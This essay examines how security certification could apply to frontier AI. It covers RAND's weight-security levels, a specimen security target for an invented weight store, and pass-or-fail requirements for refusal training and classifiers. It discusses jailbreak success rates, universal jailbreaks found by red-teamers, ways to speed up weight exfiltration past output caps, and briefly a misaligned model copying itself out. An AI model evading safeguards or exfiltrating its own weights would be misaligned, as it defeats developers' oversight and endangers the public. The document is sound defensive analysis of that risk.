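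A narrow claim is only useful if buyers can see how narrow it is. Some certification documents make this clear. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* reproduces wording that places many functions of a software application outside the evaluation and introduces a list of exclusions. But Patel warns that buyers rarely open these documents, and the basic facts in a listing are much less informative. For example, sec-certs lists a Swedish certificate for the Vectra AI platform, valid from February 2026 to February 2031, at level 2 with an added requirement for fixing flaws and no protection profile. A buyer can't tell from those facts whether any learned component was inside the boundary.

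Whether a boundary is misleading depends on what the developer says about it. A buyer can test the developer's public statement by listing the simplest ways it could be false. For each one, the buyer looks for the control that would prevent it and checks whether the evaluation laboratory examined that control or the security target only lists it as an assumption. If it is an assumption, the buyer should ask who is responsible for making it true and whether anyone independent checks it.

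atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of training slides from a company that runs evaluation laboratories, shows where to find the answers. The introduction to a security target identifies and describes the target of evaluation. The assumptions are in the security problem definition, and the objectives for the environment are in the chapter after it.

Suppose the invented developer has certified only its weight store. A thief could steal a drive from the store, an engineer could copy the decrypted weights from a server's memory, or a researcher could copy the checkpoint from the training cluster before the store encrypts it. The laboratory examined the controls against the first theft and assumed that the other two would not happen. The developer could honestly say that a drive stolen from its store is useless without the key. If it announced that its model weights were "Common Criteria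 certified", it would fail the test, because protection against two simple thefts depends on assumptions about its staff and servers that nobody outside the company has checked. It could honestly make a broader statement if separate audits covered the servers and the training cluster, and if it said which audit covered which part.

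## Writing threats and requirements for model weights

Once a developer has chosen a weight store as its boundary, it must list who might attack the store and how. Common Criteria leaves this list to the developer, who could make the product look more secure by naming only weak attackers. An outside description of weight thieves makes this harder, and the most widely used one comes from a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

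### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers focused on weights partly because training is expensive (a reported $78 million for GPT-4). They also thought weights were easier to guard than a model's architecture, because an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and most people who work with weights never need to read the whole file.

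The study divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Matching level, with examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: access control, multifactor login, best-effort encryption of weights |
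| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but existing access | SL3: narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
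| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | SL4: hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| OC5: the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5: a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

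To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), and human intelligence (including bribery and extortion).

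The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack on an average technology company was for each class of attacker. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it addresses. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them. RAND adjusted the levels after further consultation, and they are partly a matter of judgement.

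The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

RAND recommended that companies start with a security plan covering all the ways to steal weights. It also recommended moving all copies to a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them and hardening the remaining interfaces. Its other recommendations were insider threat programmes, layered defences, outside teams that imitate realistic attackers, and confidential computing, which decrypts weights only inside a trusted execution environment. RAND thought most of this was feasible within about a year. Stopping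 the strongest attackers would take longer, perhaps five years, because it requires physical bandwidth limits, isolated networks and new hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights.

### Security levels and assurance levels

A RAND security level is defined by the attacker a system should withstand, whereas an evaluation assurance level describes only how thoroughly the system was checked. SL4 is therefore not equivalent to assurance level 4, though the similar numbering makes them easy to confuse.

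Suppose the invented developer builds its weight store for SL2, whose threat model excludes insiders, and has it evaluated at assurance level 4. The evaluators would read the source code and might confirm, in great detail, that one administrator acting alone can release the decryption key. A store built for SL3 would require a second person to approve the key's release, so it would protect the weights better against a dishonest administrator even if the laboratory evaluated it only at level 2.

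The scales also differ in scope. RAND's levels apply to everything around the weights, including offices and staff, and one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can expose the weights even if every other copy is well protected. A certificate for the store alone therefore couldn't show that the developer had reached SL3. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

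A laboratory's vulnerability analysis accounts for an attacker's capability through the attack potential, but it can't reproduce a state operation. The MindSpore evaluators spent six weeks on testing, while an OC4 operation involves about 100 person-years of work. If evaluators fail to break into the store in six weeks, that is decent evidence that it would resist opportunists, but much weaker evidence that it would resist intelligence agencies.

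### What developers and policymakers did with the levels

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a policy of introducing stricter protection against misuse and weight theft if a model passed certain capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not put the required measures in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, from 2026, moved some measures, including security at one of RAND's levels, out of the company's unilateral commitments. Anthropic argued that these measures make sense only if competitors match them.

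The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's existing ASL-3 protections continue and must now cover insiders. He also reports that its recommendations for the industry refer to RAND's SL4. ASL-3 is a grade on Anthropic's own scale, which also covers misuse, so it is not the same as RAND's SL3. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and still has a separate chapter of industry-wide recommendations. A company can revise such a policy several times a year, whereas a security target stays tied to one version of a product.

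In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The evaluation nonprofit METR based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. The template includes encryption of unreleased weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them, and measures against insider threats. These measures are not required if the model is less capable than at least one model with openly available weights, presumably because a thief could download the better model. METR also suggests SL3 as the goal to meet before a developer builds, for example, a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, but notes that the code does not prescribe this threshold.

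Work on SL5, the highest security level, has moved faster than RAND's researchers suggested in their 2024 study, where they judged it impossible for the time being. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft for a task force that includes security engineers from frontier companies. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they begin with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.

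The draft's central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated network inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Training and inference on the most sensitive models happen inside the enclave, which runs only tested and signed code, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues protect more than RAND's study did, adding research software and model inputs and outputs. They also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. They leave open whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help.

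In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) went further and proposed SL5 facilities that operators could build "today using proven technologies". This can be reconciled with RAND's 2024 study, which was pessimistic about systems connected to the internet, because the new facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The invented developer could not run its ordinary service in one because it offers a web search tool and updates its classifiers weekly.

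Current practice appears to be well below SL5. The blogger attacksurfaceai estimates in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded that neither the data centres nor the AI companies could stop state-level attackers from stealing weights.

### A specimen security target for the weight store

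To turn SL3 into a requirement, the developer has to work out what crime syndicates would do to this particular product, because no evaluator could test a requirement that the store "shall thwart crime syndicates". The following example is invented and much shorter than a real security target. It covers the store and its key service, release rules and logs, and it assumes OC3 attackers.

The assets are the 2 TB checkpoint, its decryption key, the rules for releasing the key (including the list of approved server software), and the audit log.

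**Threats**

- A thief takes a drive or backup and reads the checkpoint from it.
- Somebody with stolen credentials, or an employee without permission, asks the store for the checkpoint.
- An attacker's machine poses as an approved server to obtain the key.
- An administrator acting alone releases the key or changes the release rules.
- An intruder in the store sends the checkpoint out over the network.
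- An attacker alters the log to hide any of this.

We assume that nobody copied the checkpoint before it arrived, that approved servers do not leak the decrypted weights, and that their processors accurately report what software is running. We also assume that no two custodians (the staff who may approve sensitive actions) conspire, and that guards prevent anyone from attaching a new cable to the store.

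The security objectives state that the store shall make a stolen drive useless without the key and give the key only to approved servers. It shall also prevent any one person from controlling the weights, slow down bulk copying, and keep a trustworthy record.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| **Access control.** Only custodians can read, replace or delete a checkpoint. | The evaluator tries each operation from every role, with an expired session, and by calling the storage interface directly. |
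| **Key management.** The store writes checkpoints to disk only in encrypted form, keeps the key in a hardware module, and destroys the key when the developer retires the checkpoint. | The evaluator loads a test checkpoint with known contents, searches disks and backups for it and for its key, then asks for the key after its destruction. |
| **Key release.** The key service gives the key only to a server whose signed report matches the approved list. | The evaluator submits reports with a wrong software hash, an invalid signature and an old random number. |
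| **Information flow.** Checkpoints leave only through a port connected to approved servers. All other ports together send at most 10 Mbit/s. | The evaluator tries to send a checkpoint through every other port, floods them with test data for an hour over many connections, and checks that no more than 4.5 GB gets out. A second run follows a restart. |
| **Audit.** The store records every request, approval, refusal and key release, and no single account can change the record. | The evaluator performs each action, compares the log, then tries to delete entries from every role and to fill the log until it stops recording. |
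| **Multi-person authorisation.** Exporting a checkpoint, changing the release rules or raising the output limit takes approval from two custodians. | The evaluator approves twice from one account, and alters a request between the first approval and the second. |

The specimen takes its ideas from both schemes. RAND puts approval by several people at SL3 and hardware limits on output at SL4, so the fourth requirement goes beyond SL3. Thiergart and colleagues also call for two-person approval and a hardware-protected key store, and suggest splitting a secret cryptographically so that neither person can act alone.

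Huawei had to invent a class of requirements for MindSpore, but this developer wouldn't need to. Two-person approval is an access rule with an extra condition, and the standard catalogue already has a component, FRU_RSA.1, for quotas on a resource over a period of time. Every test has a clear pass or fail result, and none depends on what the model has learned. For the last requirement, however, the tests can show only that two accounts approved a request, not that the second custodian read it.

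### What an output limit achieves

The checkpoint contains 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Copying it out at 1 Gbit/s takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 Mbit/s it takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, which gives the developer's monitoring team much longer to notice and cut the connection.

The limit only delays the theft. The developer releases a new model every eight weeks, so an undetected thief would have the current one more than five weeks before its successor came out. Making the copy take eight weeks would require a limit of about 3.3 Mbit/s. If the weights use 16 bits per number, an intruder with access to decrypted weights could shorten the copy to about 4.6 days by rounding them to 4 bits, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

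Where the developer applies the limit matters as much as how high it is. Approved servers have to load the full checkpoint, and this can't take 18.5 days for each new model, so the specimen exempts the server port. The limit therefore does nothing against an intruder who controls an inference server. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the servers in the enclave with the weights and capping what leaves the enclave. The invented developer would need a wider boundary to claim the same protection.

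A bandwidth cap at the edge of an enclave also limits the answers sent to customers. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of one), 10 Mbit/s carries about 300,000 tokens of plain text a second, before any overhead. That might be enough for a text service of moderate size but not for one that generates video. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The cap's usefulness depends partly on the ratio of model size to output. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers need other controls if the model isn't much larger than the output that must leave the enclave. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers cross the boundary.

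Network limits do not stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building, which takes minutes at any file size. The specimen relies on encryption for that case. The enclave design may make such drives more common, because transfers between enclaves that exceed the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. A competitor could also imitate the model without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its 38 attacks, and every answer it uses would leave through the permitted channel.

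### Threats that resist a product requirement

Some of the attacks RAND describes have no counterpart in the specimen because the store cannot detect them. If a foreign agency bribes two custodians, both log in correctly, both approve the export, and the store still meets its security target. The same applies if the agency places its own candidates in those jobs. The developer can vet and monitor its staff, but an evaluator would have to check that through interviews, records and site visits. At SL4, RAND also wants the company to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, which evaluators cannot check by testing a storage product.

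Supply chain attacks are only partly suitable as threats. The developer can require the store to reject unsigned software, but a chip altered in the factory might report the right software while running something else. The specimen assumes this hasn't happened, and separate certification of the hardware would have to support that assumption.

Requirements to resist undiscovered attacks are harder still to evaluate, because an evaluator has nothing to try. RAND expects capable states to have methods years ahead of public knowledge. It therefore calls for four and then eight independent layers at its higher levels, though how many are enough is still the experts' guess. A requirement can specify that a layer exists, and an evaluator can disable one layer to see whether the next still works.

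The specimen also does not cover misuse of legitimate access. In April 2026, according to attacksurfaceai, a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Perfectly secure weight storage would not have prevented this, because people can use a running model through someone else's account without accessing the weight file.

The store also cannot protect the knowledge behind the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. It renames the 2024 grades "weight security levels" and adds a parallel scale for insights, so a company might aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. Insights spread through code, documents and conversation, and some fit in a few sentences. For these, the researchers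 rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means telling fewer people the whole method.

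## Writing testable requirements for learned safeguards

The developer in the invented weight store example also uses refusal training and two classifiers as safeguards on its model. Unlike the weight store, these safeguards consist almost entirely of learned behaviour. Before a laboratory can evaluate them, somebody has to write requirements for their behaviour that a tester can mark as pass or fail.

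### Why a list is not enough

An evaluator can test each of a firewall's cipher suites because the list is finite. The results will be the same the next day, and nobody will dispute whether the firewall accepted a suite. But Patel notes that the usual tests vary one thing at a time, so they miss combinations such as resuming an old session after a certificate has been revoked.

A developer trains a classifier on examples instead of writing its rules, so there is no list of the requests it blocks. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and a correct block on one wording is weak evidence that the classifier will block another.

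The model's answers to the same request also vary, because its output is partly random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses to each unchanged request in a set, using a common default setting for randomness. Half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer by the stricter of two grading methods. A tester who sent each request only once could have recorded many of those requests as refused.

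### Deciding what counts as a failure

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. Testers usually report the share of attempts that succeed, but this share depends heavily on who or what grades the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three models. One kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when a program graded the answers by keywords, and 2.7% when a language model graded them according to detailed instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

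A requirement has to define harmful help before testing starts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's input and output classifiers, shows one way to do this. The grader has a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and the safeguard fails if an answer covers at least a set number of them. The grader also considers technical depth and whether the answer offers concrete steps.

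A laboratory would also need a rule for responses that the grading model refuses to grade, such as having a human expert grade them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. These were about as long as the other responses, and none was a refusal by the model under test. Counting them as successful blocks would have understated the attacks' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

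### The British method

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, proposed a five-step procedure in February 2025. According to AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
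3. Collect evidence, such as attacks by outside testers and results on existing datasets, and have third parties gather or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

The first three steps resemble a security target and its evaluation. The fourth has no equivalent in a certificate for a fixed version. In the fifth, the developer decides, whereas in Common Criteria a laboratory and a scheme do.

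AISI suggests turning a usage policy into a requirement, for example that the safeguards must stop people from using the model for malicious cyber attacks. This states the purpose well, but probably no current system could meet it if it were taken literally. BSI had the same problem with its requirement to detect every fake finger, and solved it with a fixed collection of fakes. A safeguard requirement needs a similar limit, and there are at least four ways to set one. The example requirements below are for the invented inference service, and their numbers are illustrative.

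| Form | Specimen requirement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule | The service sends no part of an answer until the output classifier has approved the whole answer. | The evaluator replaces the classifier with test programs that approve, block, crash, respond late or return nonsense. On every route to the customer, only approved answers arrive. |
| Bounded error rate | The service gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of harmful requests from a stated population, and blocks fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. | The laboratory draws 299 harmful requests at random, which the developer has never seen, and tries each once. None produces harmful help. The service blocks at most 12 of 2,000 randomly drawn ordinary requests. |
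| Minimum attacker effort | An experienced attacker needs more than 40 hours to find a method that gets harmful help across the stated categories. | Ten outside testers work for 40 hours each and may use automated tools. None finds a method that succeeds on more than 10 of 50 requests held back for the final test. |
| Required response | The service blocks a newly reported method within 24 hours. If it cannot, the developer restricts access to the affected capability within 72 hours. | The evaluator reports five working methods, unannounced, over three months. After each deadline, the service blocks at least 45 of 50 new requests that use the method, or the restriction is in force. The service still passes the test on ordinary requests. |

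The deterministic rule is the easiest to test, for the same reasons that a mediator controlling access to files is easy to test. The test doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement, so the result still holds after a classifier update as long as the surrounding program stays the same. But a service could pass with a classifier that approves everything. The other three forms are meant to address whether the safeguards make the right decisions.

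### What 299 clean trials show

Suppose a safeguard misses a share *p* of harmful requests. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 299 trials, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. A safeguard that misses 1% or more would therefore pass all 299 trials less than 5% of the time, so a result with no misses supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With 298 trials, the chance is just over 5%.

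A laboratory that allowed one miss would need 473 trials to make the same claim. It could also require more confidence. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that typically allows a 0.1% chance of error and withholds a certificate if the evidence is too weak. With that chance of error, the laboratory would need 688 trials with no misses.

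Good safeguards can easily fail the test too. A service with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of passing. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer might therefore keep submitting new versions until one passes. The invented developer produces 20 classifier updates in 20 weeks. If each had a true miss rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. A scheme would need to limit such retries or require stronger evidence after each failure.

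If a safeguard has a 1% miss rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that probability below 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05%, and a laboratory would need about 5,800 trials without a miss to support the claim. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how often an attack succeeds over repeated attempts, and comparing attacks using the same number of responses for each. The developer can also limit repeated attempts with a deterministic rule that suspends an account after, say, five blocked requests, though attackers can open new accounts.

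### Attackers do not sample at random

These calculations assume that each request is drawn independently from the same population. A real attacker reads each answer before choosing the next request, and tries more of whatever works.

Suppose the invented service fails on every request in one unusual style, which makes up 0.1% of the test population, and on no others. It would pass the 299-trial test about 74% of the time. The claim that its miss rate is below 1% would be true, but an attacker who discovered the style would succeed every time.

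*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a method for choosing the instructions of a language model that screens requests, with a statistical bound on the share of attacks the model misses. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee does not cover adaptive attackers and may no longer hold if the mix of attacks, the users or the screening model changes. The method controls only missed attacks, and controlling both misses and excessive blocking remains an open problem.

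Assumptions about the attacks themselves have not removed the difficulty. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a request and combines the model's answers, came with a formal certificate that assumed an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually, and replaced the assumption with one that allows a small probability of success. The new assumption is more realistic, but the probability comes from experiments with known attacks, and a new attack may behave differently.

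An average can also hide large differences between requests. *Lumos* (2025) tested ten harmful prompts, each with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks, and calculated bounds on the probability of a safe answer. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the probability was at least 54% for seven prompts but at most 21% for the other three. The average bounds, 52% and 76%, describe none of them well. As with silicone and gelatine fingers, a laboratory should report each category separately and require the service to pass in every one. This multiplies the number of trials, to 2,990 for ten categories.

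Error rates are still useful for identifying safeguards that barely work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared several defences with 300 attempts each. Against one class of attacks, the success rate was 74% without a defence and 3% with a guard model, a separate model that screens content. Five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference. A developer using one of those five could have described it truthfully in a security target, and only measurement would have shown how little it did. The 3% rate is about nine successes, so even if all the attempts were independent, a laboratory could claim only that the true rate was below roughly 5%.

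### Measuring attacker effort

A requirement for minimum attacker effort lets testers adapt their attacks, which addresses the main weakness of a fixed test set. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results of this kind for models released up to October 2025. AISI's testers posed as attackers and, in every system they tested, found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests.

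AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which AISI describes as a roughly fortyfold increase in effort. Both systems would have failed a pass-or-fail requirement to prevent universal jailbreaks, so the results would not have shown the improvement.

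The result applies only to that comparison. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks could defeat some other recent systems, and even the better-protected systems were often much weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The invented developer therefore can't assume that the model it releases in eight weeks will be at least as well protected as its current one.

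The number of testers limits what a clean result can show. If none of ten testers succeeds within 40 hours, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of comparable testers would succeed in that time, which is weak evidence about a service with thousands of hostile users.

The choice of testers also matters, because people from different organisations are less likely to all overlook the same weakness. Testers for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an updated version of Anthropic's classifiers, came from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, the British and American government institutes, and the research organisation FAR.AI. Human hours may also become a poor measure of testing effort, since AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The specimen therefore allows automated tools,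 and a complete requirement would also set a computing budget.

### From hours to risk

Forty hours is an arbitrary figure unless someone can explain why it would deter an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could derive such a figure. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AISI staff and outside researchers worked on this one, which covers a hypothetical developer and an unnamed route to large-scale harm.

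Experts write a set of requests that represents what a novice would ask along that route. Each tester then tries to get the model to answer them. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards), and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards.

Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer measures their effect separately. The main testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned one and adds time to their score. A second group finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

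The next step estimates what the delay does to an attacker. Suppose a novice makes four useful requests a day, and 80 answers from the unguarded model would give that person a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those 80 requests takes another 15 days, the novice reaches the same 10% only after 35 days. Clymer and colleagues write this as

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

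where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number the novice makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success without and with the safeguards.

Many novices will give up before day 35. The developer therefore averages the chance of success over how long people are willing to persist, then multiplies the result by the expected number of attempts and the damage from a success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system to get the risk the system adds, which must stay below a threshold.

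The method in AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* is meant to connect safeguard measurements to thresholds for deployment decisions. This improves on MindSpore's pass marks, which came from the product's own results. But the new thresholds depend on expert guesses about how many people will try to get past the safeguards and how long they will persist, and an evaluator cannot test those guesses in a laboratory. Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that safeguards hinder attackers only by taking up their time. The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, and poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

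### Responding to a failure

Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers no longer have to spend seven hours finding one. A minimum-effort requirement measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, so it provides little information about security after one is published. The required response is meant to cover that period.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer searches continuously for new jailbreaks, pays others to report them, and retrains the model and classifiers on them every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices still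 needed time to carry out an attack. A one-month response would be too slow for a threat that takes only days.

An evaluator can test the developer's response to a reported attack without predicting the next one. AISI's record suggests that working attacks would be available for the test. Under the specimen requirement, the evaluator uses new requests that apply the reported method, because a developer could otherwise pass by blocking the exact text of the report. The evaluator also repeats the test on ordinary requests, because the quickest way to stop a new attack is to block far too many requests.

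This form of requirement does not cover whether the service was safe before the report, so it cannot stand alone. It also concerns the developer's staff as much as the product. Common Criteria already has assurance requirements for fixing flaws, but the specimen requirement adds a deadline and several months of observation. A developer could still meet the deadline during those months and become slower afterwards.

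### Would supplementary packages help?

A functional package is a reusable set of functional requirements. The ICCC abstract that proposes mediators also suggests that, in the longer term, protection profiles could add functional packages to cover probabilistic outputs. It includes no draft requirements, so the examples above are only a guess at what those packages would contain.

If developers used a shared package instead of each writing their own requirements, all services would face the same definition of harmful help, the same categories and the same pass marks, and buyers could compare the results. The technical community behind the profile could set the thresholds, so developers could no longer derive them from their own products. A requirement can account for random outputs by stating a rate and a confidence level.

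Keeping the test requests secret would be harder. The American scheme publishes its tests in advance, which is harmless for cipher suites because a firewall that accepts exactly the right suites has met the requirement. But a developer that knew the 299 harmful requests could train its classifier to block those and little else. The package would therefore have to publish the method for writing and sampling requests, while the laboratories kept the requests secret. The laboratories could use each request only once, because the developer runs the service and can record everything they send. Testing every weekly classifier update would use about 15,500 harmful requests a year for a single category.

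International guidance does not yet fill this gap. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public institutes, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* recommends defining precisely what a test measures, checking that it has enough items, and comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. A package could adopt these recommendations, but the guidance mainly concerns capability tests and explicitly excludes safeguard testing.

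A functional package could hold the deterministic rule and the bounded error rate, since both describe what the service does. Attacker effort fits better in the vulnerability analysis, and the required response in the assurance requirements for fixing flaws. The proposed package is therefore worth pursuing as one part of a profile. On its own, it would probably certify performance against a fixed population of requests but not against attackers who adapt. Even a profile with all four forms of requirement would need repeated testing, and Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

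## Turning baseline security lists into a shared protection profile

In the weight store and safeguard examples, the invented developer wrote its own requirements, so it could have left out anything it expected to fail. A protection profile would remove that choice by giving every developer the same threats and requirements. It could start from lists of basic AI security measures published by governments and standards bodies. But these lists tell organisations what to do, and many of their provisions are too vague for an evaluator to reach a verdict.

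### The lists and their status

The most complete list began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with 13 principles that range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. DSIT, the department responsible, received 123 responses when it consulted on the plan, and 80% of respondents supported it.

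The government intended the code as the basis for an international standard. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, published its version that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which divides the 13 principles into 72 provisions. In December it adopted a successor, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has the higher status of a European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the new standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Of the new standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 are only recommendations, including one that developers use independent security testers.

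*ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Mueck, 2026) describes EN 304 223 as one of the documents ETSI writes for worldwide use. It contrasts these with harmonised standards, which give a presumption of conformity with European law once the EU's Official Journal lists them.

Two related documents have lagged behind. The British government promised to update its code to match ETSI's text, but the page that hosts the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no update in May 2026. The other document, ETSI's companion TS 104 216, matters more for certification because it is meant to explain how to evaluate a system against the provisions. EN 304 223 already refers readers to it, but in January 2026 the trade association techUK, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, described it as still in development.

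The American counterpart is at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, plans a series of overlays, each adapting controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue to one use of AI. So far it has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft overlay on 20 October 2026. Its title is new because a September executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". One of the five proposed overlays would cover security controls for developers, and NIST also plans to address model weights. Until NIST drafts the developer overlay, anyone writing a profile would have to work mainly from ETSI's text.

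### From a provision to a test

ETSI addresses its provisions to organisations, whereas a functional requirement describes what a product does, so profile writers would have to sort the provisions first. All five provisions under the first principle concern training and informing staff, which no product test could check. The duty to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy could go with the assurance requirements for fixing flaws. Other provisions could become functional requirements, but only after the profile writers make decisions that ETSI left open.

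One such provision requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" for model weights that could be confidential. ETSI took the phrase unchanged from the British code. The provision does not state what the protections should be proportionate to, and elsewhere ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk. One company could decide that an encrypted drive is proportionate and another that it needs an isolated network, and an evaluator would have no basis for failing either.

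To convert the provision, the authors first choose an attacker, such as the insiders in RAND's class OC3. The other steps follow from that choice:

- **Threat:** an employee with ordinary access copies a checkpoint and takes it to a competitor.
- **Objective:** the product shall prevent any one person from obtaining readable weights.
- **Functional requirement:** the product exports a checkpoint only in encrypted form, and only after two custodians approve.
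- **Test:** the evaluator loads a test checkpoint with known contents and tries to export it from every role with one approval. The evaluator then exports it with two approvals and searches the resulting file for the known contents.

The requirement no longer needs the word "proportionate", because the authors have decided for every developer which attacker the product must resist.

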